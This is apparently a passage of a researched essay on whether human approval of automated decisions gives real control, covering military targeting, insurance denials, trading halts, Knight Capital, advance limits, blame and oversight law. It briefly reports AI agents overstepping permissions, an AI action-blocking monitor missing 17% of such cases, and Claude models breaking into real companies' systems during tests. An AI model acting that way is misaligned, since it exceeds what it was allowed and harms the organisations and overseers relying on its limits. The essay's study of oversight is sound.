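The public figures show how long people took in some cases and how often they refused in one other, but never both for the same case.

| | Number of decisions | Reviewers | Time for each | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes on Iran | over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | not public | not public | not public |
| Gaza, according to officers | up to 37,000 people marked | not public | about 20 seconds | not public |
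| Cigna | over 300,000 denials in two months | no full count | 1.2 seconds on average | not public |
| Claude Code | not public | not public | not public | 7% of requests |

Many critics say approval has become a formality. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears this is true of targeting because people will rely on what the machine tells them. Woodcock and Dorsey describe operators "ratifying outputs rather than independently interrogating underlying intelligence". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Gaza officer and the former Cigna doctor made similar criticisms of their own work.

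High volume makes automation bias more likely, but it can also occur when people have only one decision to make. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* had a single aircraft to judge when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, names automation bias as a primary cause, because the crew trusted a label on the display over data that contradicted it. Crootof argues more broadly that the Pentagon should repair its whole process for selecting targets, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

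The other interpretation is that people do the checking at another time. A short final approval can be reasonable if somebody has already examined the case thoroughly. A surgeon, for example, needs only seconds for a last look at a patient's wristband because the diagnosis has already been worked out over weeks. Military lawyers may have studied a target months ahead. Cigna could say that its medical experts made the necessary judgments when they drew up the list of diagnoses. A programmer who approves everything automatically may read the finished code line by line afterward.

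This reading fits software best, where people can often review the result before it matters and restore what the agent broke. It fits Cigna less well, because the later stage was an appeal that the company expected few patients to make. In Minab, the procedure included an earlier stage, in which analysts were supposed to revalidate old targets. Some staff assumed that Maven would notice stale records, and Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility. Targets were no longer being checked at the final approval, and no one made sure that they were checked elsewhere.

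An organisation could find out which reading is true of its own system by planting errors at two points. During an exercise, for example, a military could put 50 false records, such as schools labelled as barracks, into its target database and add another 50 directly to the list awaiting final approval. If checking has moved to an earlier stage, staff will remove most of the first 50 before anyone proposes an attack, but many of the second 50 will get through. If approval is a formality and no other check has replaced it, most of both sets will get through. If the approvers catch most of the second set, their review is effective, even if it is quick.

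Ordinary logs could also show whether approvers refuse less often late in a shift, as Turan's simulated reviewers did, and whether they open any evidence before answering. A refusal rate that stays the same when the machine's error rate doubles would be a bad sign. To know the error rate, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of approved decisions. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

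Some of this evidence may be impossible to recover for the war in Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, so hardly any strikes without it are available for comparison. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, reports that the US military says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. The records of who approved each target, and when, may still exist.

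Companies are also handing some of the checking to other machines. After the strike on Minab, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence on a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. Anthropic's auto mode uses an AI model to decide which of a coding agent's actions to block. In the company's own test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Nobody has published a miss rate for tired programmers, so it is unclear whether they would do better or worse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself. Planted errors could be used to test these automated checkers too, and a machine that reviews 1,000 targets in a minute would be easy to test when there is little other work.

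## Setting limits and instructions before the work begins

Van den Bosch and colleagues write that people can keep some control over a machine they cannot supervise directly by defining in advance when and how it may act. On this view, a doctor could control a triage agent by setting its limits the evening before her shift, when nobody is waiting for a bed.

She could give the agent an instruction, which tells it what to aim for, such as giving intensive-care beds to the patients most likely to benefit. She could also set a limit, which rules out an action whatever the aim. For example, she might forbid the agent to send home any patient with severe symptoms. Or she could set an automatic stop, which halts the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as two intensive-care beds filled within ten minutes.

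An agent has to interpret its instructions, so it may misread vague ones. A separate program can enforce a limit without understanding the task, but it would also block reasonable exceptions, such as discharging a dying patient who wants to go home. A stop works only if the measurement that triggers it gives early warning of the harm, the machine halts before the harm grows too large, and halting is safe.

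### How trading halts work

US stock exchanges have had circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading across the whole market, since 1988. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Stevenson (2026) explains in *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes* that computerised strategies for protecting institutions from losses sold more as prices fell, which pushed prices down further.

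Today's rules for halting US stock trading use the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how they operated during four halts in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Before trading opens, a computer system calculates three trigger levels from the previous day's closing value. If the index closed at 5,000, the triggers are 4,650 (a 7% fall), 4,350 (13%) and 4,000 (20%). From 9:30 am the system receives a new index value every second and compares it with these levels, so no person has to judge whether the fall is serious enough to halt trading.

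If the index falls by 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds for 15 minutes. A 13% fall has the same effect. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 pm. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

During the pause, traders can read the news, work out how much they can afford to lose and decide at what price they would buy or sell. Many exchanges let them cancel old orders and queue new ones. Staff from the exchanges, regulators and clearing organisations confer by phone. In March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange opened this call whenever a halt looked likely and kept it open until every stock was trading again.

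After a 15-minute halt, each stock's main exchange starts an auction to match the waiting orders, and the other exchanges wait for it to finish. Nobody has to approve the restart. All S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. People still decide what to buy and sell, but they have given up deciding when to stop trading.

One exchange, CME, left that decision to its staff. CME trades contracts on the future value of stock indexes. It did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. They took about a minute each time, although they were already on the line and expecting a halt. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The options exchanges also received some trades after the halts began and cancelled about 5,000 of them.

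### Whether the pauses work

A halt does not prevent the market from falling further. On 12 March 2020, trading stopped when the index was down 7%, but the index still closed down 9.5%. On 16 March it closed down 12%. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concludes that the halts seem to have calmed the market without causing harm, because prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. But the group consisted of exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from investment firms, so it was judging a system its members ran. Prices might also have settled without a halt.

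Two other studies examined the same four halts. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that returns stabilised after the halts, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. It also tested for a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in, and found that traders tended to hold back instead. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened, but that people bought more of the stocks that had been hit hardest. Its overall conclusion is also favourable. All four halts happened within ten days during a single crisis, so neither study can show how halts would work in a different kind of crash.

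Pauses in individual stocks are more common, but the evidence on them conflicts. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied Nasdaq trading under rules that US exchanges introduced after May 2010, and found that pauses helped traders work out what a stock was worth but made prices less stable afterwards. By contrast, Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that volatility fell after pauses in Tokyo. Tokyo sets its triggers in yen, so stocks at different prices can move by different percentages before trading stops. Kasahara and Yamada used these differences to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the price swing that caused it. The benefit was small for volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when people would most want a pause to help.

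Both studies found that pauses help people set prices, but their results differ on whether the market is calmer afterwards. The finding about prices matters more for human control because it suggests that people use the extra time.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

On 1 August 2012 the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

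Knight had installed new code on the program's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new kind of order switched it on. The function broke each large order into small ones and relied on a counter to stop when the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to a different part of the program without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending small orders long after it had bought or sold enough.

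In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The firm lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight did have a limit on paper. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated could hold no more than $2 million, but the firm had not connected this figure to the program that sent the orders. A total of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes is about $2.5 million a second, so at the average speed the account passed its limit in less than a second, faster than most drivers can take back the wheel. The effect of any delay in stopping is easy to calculate:

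position when trading stops = limit + growth per second × seconds of delay

An automatic block that took a tenth of a second would have left Knight with about $2.25 million in unwanted positions. If a person had needed a minute to disconnect the program, the total would have been about $150 million, roughly a fortieth of what Knight ended up with.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, so they could have made that slower stop. But their monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. At one point, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were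 working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Staff had also received warnings before the market opened. From about 8 am, an internal system sent them 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

The SEC says that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. But a working stop would have responded to the size of the account, so nobody would have needed to find the missed server or read the emails. Knight already had such a stop for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The market-wide halts could not replace it because they respond to a fall in the whole index, and Knight was buying some stocks while selling others.

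### Limits on weapons and software agents

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to control autonomous weapons largely through limits set before an attack. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select and strike targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. In 2021 it called on governments to ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack. It also proposed allowing their use only where no civilians are present, and requiring people to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

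A commander who launches such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. She has to judge the whole attack from what she knows at the start, and a larger area or a longer attack leaves more room for something to change. If civilian vehicles arrive independently at a steady average rate, then

chance of at least one arrival = 1 − e^(−arrivals per km² per hour × km² × hours)

If civilian vehicles arrive at a rate of one per square kilometre every ten hours, a weapon active over one square kilometre for an hour has about a 10% chance of encountering one. Over five square kilometres for six hours, the chance is 95%. Limiting the targets to tanks would protect most of these vehicles, though not one that stopped beside a tank. Allowing only one strike would prevent the weapon from repeating a mistake. However, a weapon confined to one square kilometre for an hour may find nothing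 to attack, so commanders will have a reason to ask for wider limits.

Permission settings do a similar job for software agents. A user or employer can specify which files an agent may read or change, which programs it may run, which websites it may contact and how much money it may spend. The settings can allow each kind of action, refuse it or require a person's approval. An agent may misread a written instruction such as "Do not delete anything" or lose track of it in a long task, but a limit, such as an account without permission to delete files, holds even if the agent tries to delete them.

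Permissions that seem reasonable on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send emails can leak the records.

### What advance decisions leave out

People can seldom examine every case their instructions will cover. In TNO's triage simulation, a patient's symptoms could be mild, average or severe. If the other five factors on the card each had only two values, there would be 96 kinds of patient. The unit could also have zero to three intensive-care beds and zero to six ward beds free, which would make 2,688 situations, without counting who else is waiting. The doctor's instructions were her views on four personal factors. A formula can turn these views into a decision for all 2,688 situations, but she will never have considered most of them.

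Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that an agent must improvise when its instructions do not settle what to do, and may then act against the person's values. In their experiment, the agent that was instructed in advance followed the guidelines less often than teams in which the person could still make decisions.

People also change their aims as they work, and the agents in this experiment could not adjust. Van den Bosch and colleagues point to newer methods for detecting changes in a person's intentions, but say more research is needed to show whether these methods help teams follow guidelines. An agent that guessed its operator's new aims would also make the instructions less predictable, and predictability is a large part of their value.

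The person who sets a limit has to notice when it no longer suits the situation, and the AI system may not alert them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. Anyone relying on a limit therefore needs to check that it is in force and that the conditions it was designed for still hold.

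Some of those conditions can have their own automatic stops. If a hospital tested its triage agent with up to 20 patients, the agent could call a doctor when the twenty-first arrived. Permissions could expire after a day unless somebody renewed them. But a hospital can only monitor the conditions it has thought of, and renewing permissions every morning could become as reflexive as approving single actions.

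Even a precise threshold needs someone to judge whether it is still right. South Korea halts its stock market for 20 minutes after an 8% fall, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that by 26 June it had done so five times that year. The market may have been unusually turbulent, or the threshold may have become too sensitive, and the number of halts is not enough to tell which. In the US, Stevenson reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.36% on 5 November 2026 and its companies lost nearly $3 trillion in value without triggering a halt. Whether trading should have stopped depends on what the halts are for, which can't be determined from the index.

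### Rehearsal, narrow limits and review

Defenders of advance control can accept that no plan covers everything and still argue that rehearsals will expose many of the gaps, narrow limits will keep the remaining mistakes small, and reviews after each failure will improve the plan.

The history of trading halts supports this reply. The organisations that distribute US market data test the halts four times a year, and every exchange must take part at least twice. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse a 20% fall for the first time, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening the next morning. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it successfully that September. The procedure has never been needed, so without the rehearsal the exchanges might not have found the disagreement until the morning after a crash.

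Reviews have also led to changes in the limits. According to the SEC, the thresholds until February 2013 were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, an index of only 30 companies. After March 2020, CME changed its rules so that index futures resume trading five minutes before stocks reopen, which gives stock traders an indication of where prices are heading. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also suggests that practice may be one reason stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt.

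Teams can rehearse how they will work together as well as when they will stop. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, offer six guidelines for planning the work of people and agents around time:

- **Anticipation:** forecast the workload and the need for resources, so that the team can act before a shortage.
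- **Adaptive task allocation:** plan how the division of work will change with urgency and workload.
- **Prepared routines:** practise responses that the team can start quickly.
- **Adaptable informing and performing:** adjust how much information people receive and how independently the agents act.
- **Trust calibration:** build explanations and critical questions into the work, so that people trust an agent as much as it deserves.
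- **Continuous monitoring:** keep track of performance, cooperation and people's condition, and revise the plan accordingly.

The prepared routines include "plays", a term from sport for coordinated actions that a team has agreed on beforehand. An emergency unit could have a play for a sudden rush, in which the agent takes all the mild cases, a second doctor comes down from the ward, and the agent gives explanations only on request. The doctor would start it with a single command instead of working out a new division of labour while patients wait. The plan can also include points where she steps in, especially before decisions with serious ethical consequences.

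Neerincx and colleagues base the guidelines on existing research and two expert workshops, and have not tested whether teams that follow them keep more control. People under stress tend to stick to their first choice, so it makes sense to prepare that choice in calmer conditions. But a team might also stick to a play that did not suit the situation. Training should therefore include some scenarios where the right response is to abandon the play.

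The defence is weaker when people cannot safely stop the machine or undo what it has done. Exchanges can easily rehearse a halt, suspend trading for 15 minutes and cancel bad trades that still go through. A military can rehearse an attack too, but the enemy may behave differently from the exercise, and the military cannot undo a strike on the wrong building.

To be useful, a review must also look beyond the latest mistake. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight Capital accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, the firm did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

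## Whether the person can fairly be held responsible

After a failure like Knight Capital's, a regulator can spend months working out who should have prevented it, but the person operating the system may have had only seconds to act. Suppose the triage agent recommends the ordinary ward for a patient, the doctor confirms after 20 seconds, and the patient dies of a condition listed on the second page of his file. The doctor's name is on the decision, so the hospital's inquiry will probably start with her.

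Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition doesn't settle whether the operator can fairly be blamed, because the person who understands the system and must answer for it may be a designer or a manager. *When Doctors and AI Interact* bases responsibility on the premise that the person could have acted differently. An operator under pressure could have done so only if she understood the system, had time to act and had the authority to refuse.

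The doctor had the authority, and she may also have understood the agent if the hospital had told her which facts it ignored. But if a file takes 90 seconds to read and a patient arrives every minute, she could not have read every file, and she had no sign that this one was different. It would be fairer to hold her responsible if the first screen had shown a warning, or if she had been looking at her phone, as the Uber operator in Tempe was. Cigna's doctors have a weaker excuse because the insurance claims they handled could have waited.

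A person's authority to override an AI system can be weaker in practice than on paper. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that the law requires a person who can override the system, while "the systems penalize exactly that person". For example, a doctor who can accept advice with one click but must justify every rejection in writing is less free to refuse it during a rush than the rules suggest.

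Responsibility can also go back to an earlier decision, as it does for a drunk driver. A manager who gave one doctor 28 checks an hour had days to think about it and could have calculated that most patients would wait too long. If he had the budget for a second doctor, it is fairer to blame him than her.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines cause. He called this a responsibility gap.

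Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presents a version of his thought experiment in which a general sends an aircraft flown by AI to attack a metal factory, and the aircraft bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The general did not order the bombing, Sparrow argues that the programmers could not have predicted it, and punishing the software would be pointless.

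*In the loop, out of sync*, a paper on how people assign blame, summarises Köhler and colleagues' reply that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of such cases. Negligence doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular harm. Suppose a hospital knows that its agent is wrong 10% of the time and that its doctors, at the pace it sets, stop half the mistakes. About 50 of every 1,000 recommendations will then be wrong and take effect. Nobody can predict which patients will suffer, but the managers can know roughly how many, and they can fairly be asked why they chose that pace.

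This reply is weaker when a system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, because it is hard to say that anyone should have known. It is also weaker when the failure is spread across many people, as officials say it was in the Minab strike. An institution can be badly at fault even if no single employee did anything serious enough for a court to punish.

### How blame settles on the operator

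The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which people blame someone but choose the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest person, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, despite having had only limited control over what happened.

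One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automated flight had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the instruments were least reliable. Elish argues that public attention to pilot error hid the role of the automation's design.

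The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's choices had made a collision more likely, but the operator could probably have prevented this one by watching the road, so she is a poor example of someone blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

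Experiments suggest that the public blames the nearest person, even when the system's design has taken away much of that person's control. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two studies in which 780 people read about an AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who then died. In the first, participants held a nurse about equally responsible whether the system needed her approval or she could only step in when necessary. They held her much less responsible if she had no part in the system's decisions once it was running.

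The second study also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions, which made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the nurse. People blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more when the system failed the conditions, though the effects were fairly small. A hospital can therefore be blamed for a badly designed system without the nurse being blamed any less. The participants were judging short written stories, and a jury that heard days of evidence about the nurse's workload might be more lenient.

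### Commanders, employers and designers

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable, even if they were not at the scene, if they knew or should have known that their forces would break the laws of war and could have intervened but didn't. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes basing the whole definition of meaningful human control on this doctrine. It argues that because commanders don't directly control every engagement, the necessary control is whatever allows them to command responsibly.

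This moves the test from the few seconds an operator has to the days or weeks a commander spends planning an operation. A commander can ask how often the system is wrong and how many targets each reviewer will have to check. But Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* points out that the doctrine depends on what was reasonably foreseeable, which is unclear for commanders who use AI, and suggests that applying the traditional doctrine to them may be unfair.

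Command responsibility also usually requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine cannot form criminal intent, and an operator who made an honest mistake under pressure may not have committed a crime, so there may be no crime for which to hold the commander responsible. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting both command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) finds the doctrine sound in theory but identifies serious problems in practice, and argues that these problems alone should not prevent its use.

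Leaders may use AI systems to avoid feeling responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that layers of computation and confidence scores can let leaders experience violence as something a procedure authorised.

In civilian life, employers and manufacturers can be held liable without proof of a crime. After Knight Capital's failure, the SEC fined the firm $12 million and brought no case against the technician who missed the eighth server. One practical reason to prefer this is that making a hospital pay gives it a reason to hire another doctor, while punishing a doctor doesn't change the number of patients per shift. The incentive fails if the fine is smaller than the new doctor's salary, and holding the employer liable doesn't excuse an operator who could easily have prevented the harm.

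### What drone operators felt

People can feel less responsible for a decision even when they are still fully responsible for it. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) measured this feeling in 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some blocks of trials, an AI system made a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario.

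Some cases were clear, either because an attack put no civilians at risk or because there was no good reason to attack. In the moral cases, an attack could kill enemies but also harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. After seeing the outcome of each decision, participants rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

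| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small for a scale that covers 200 points, and participants still felt strongly responsible in every condition. The deadline's effect was clearest in the moral cases, where the rating fell from 73.8 to 70.3.

The two declines in felt responsibility may mean different things. Someone with 4 seconds has less opportunity to consider the case, so her slightly lower rating could be accurate. A machine's recommendation doesn't reduce her time or her authority to refuse, so if it makes her feel less responsible, that feeling is probably less accurate.

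The researchers also expected the deadline to change decisions, but they report an effect only of the type of case. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the moral ones. The lack of a reported deadline effect is weak evidence that haste is harmless, because the published statistics imply that this analysis covered only about 28 people, and because an attack rate can stay the same while people attack in different cases.

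The team's later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested errors more directly by making some AI recommendations obviously wrong. Military participants were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, but the shorter deadline did not increase this effect. Swaroop and colleagues' participants, however, followed more bad advice when a timer was running. The results may differ because the errors in the military task were obvious enough to recognise in seconds. The military participants again felt less responsible when they used AI, especially under the short deadline, though they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the advice was wrong.

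The preprint's supplementary materials show how hard the moral cases were. The researchers asked five expert officers about 55 difficult scenarios and kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack. The experts chose to attack 20% of the time in those 15, so four of the five held back in each. If the 2025 experiment used the same set, its participants attacked three times as often as the experts.

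*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a related study with cadets, found that the AI's behaviour influenced moral decisions and that cadets reported less responsibility with both of the AI systems tested. An indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an effect, rose in morally challenging situations. People's reports of their own responsibility can therefore differ from the results of such measures. Cadets may also be unusual, since *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found signs of a weaker sense of agency in junior cadets than in civilians, even when the cadets chose freely.

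Having several options can make people feel responsible for something they couldn't prevent. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system narrowed the six possible actions to four, two or one for three groups and left all six for a fourth, and everyone could also reject all the actions offered. People with one option felt less responsible than those in the other three groups, which did not differ clearly from each other.

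People who had been choosing among several options reported more responsibility just after the last emergency, which ended in a crash whatever anyone did. Limiting people to one action also produced the most accurate decisions, because the AI always left the right one available. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices", which keep operators feeling responsible without giving them real influence. Rejecting everything seems to have been one of these, since it could not save the drone, and people did it in less than 2% of decisions.

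### What the law gives the operator

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving operators a right to the conditions they need. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". The Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

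Article 14 does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

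Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. It specifies how many people must check a decision only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor could argue that "support" includes help from a colleague when the queue grows, or that nobody can effectively oversee 28 decisions an hour, but a regulator or court would have to agree.

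The duty to keep people aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider could train the doctor to recognise the bias, but her hospital could then give her a workload that makes it almost unavoidable.

The 2023 US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. These provisions help operators understand the systems, but the directive doesn't say how long a judgement should take or how many people should share the work. It exempts some defensive weapons from its special senior review if an operator supervises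 them and they intercept attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Time pressure during an attack therefore leads to less scrutiny beforehand, when people still have time for it.

A United Nations group of government experts spent three years preparing possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would have states limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, make sure people can deactivate the weapons in time, train operators and reduce automation bias.

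The draft covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening in those steps. A system that proposes 1,000 targets for hurried officers to approve would apparently fall outside this definition because a person takes part. The rules would then not apply to the approvals where human control may be weakest in practice. Governments also disagree about what the wording requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the final text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

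In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports the provisions on human control but regrets that the draft no longer restricts these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time the weapon strikes. With targets restricted in this way, the commander could rule out this kind of error without having to watch for it.

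ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, the countries in the UN's conventional weapons treaty agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) adds that around 100 countries had wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the treaty need consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an accord. For now, the UN process does not give operators more time or more colleagues.

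### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and compared what they require people to do with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the required oversight. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff.

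A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent without human oversight would make 100 harmful decisions a year, and a doctor who checks them would stop 30. If the hospital uses the agent equally often either way, her checks reduce the harm to 70. But if the promise of oversight persuades the hospital to use it on twice as many patients, the agent makes 200 harmful decisions and 140 get past her. More generally, oversight increases the total harm if

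growth in use > 1 ÷ (1 − share of harmful decisions stopped)

With 30% stopped, the break-even point is about 1.43 times the original use. The formula leaves out any benefits of the extra use, and nobody has measured how much oversight rules increase the use of AI.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach for the European rules.

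There are good reasons to keep a duty of oversight as well. Hospitals and armies may adopt AI whatever the law says about overseers, and someone who stops 30 out of 100 harmful decisions is then much better than nobody. A legal right to override the AI gives a doctor some protection against a manager who wants her to accept every recommendation. A duty also gives injured people something to enforce. Cigna's customers would have found the signatures harder to challenge in court without the promise of a medical director's decision.

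Green's proposal also has drawbacks. Public review takes time, and during a pandemic a hospital might have to treat patients for months without a tool that would have helped them. A test before deployment can become outdated if the hospital later doubles the workload.

Regulators could combine the approaches by requiring evidence that oversight is effective, as Article 14 demands. Before using a triage agent, a hospital would test how many planted errors its doctors stopped at the intended number of patients per hour. If they stopped too few, the hospital would have to add staff, reduce the workload or not use the agent. Its licence could then state the highest workload at which the doctors had passed. A doctor who received more patients than that could show an inquiry that the hospital had exceeded its limit.
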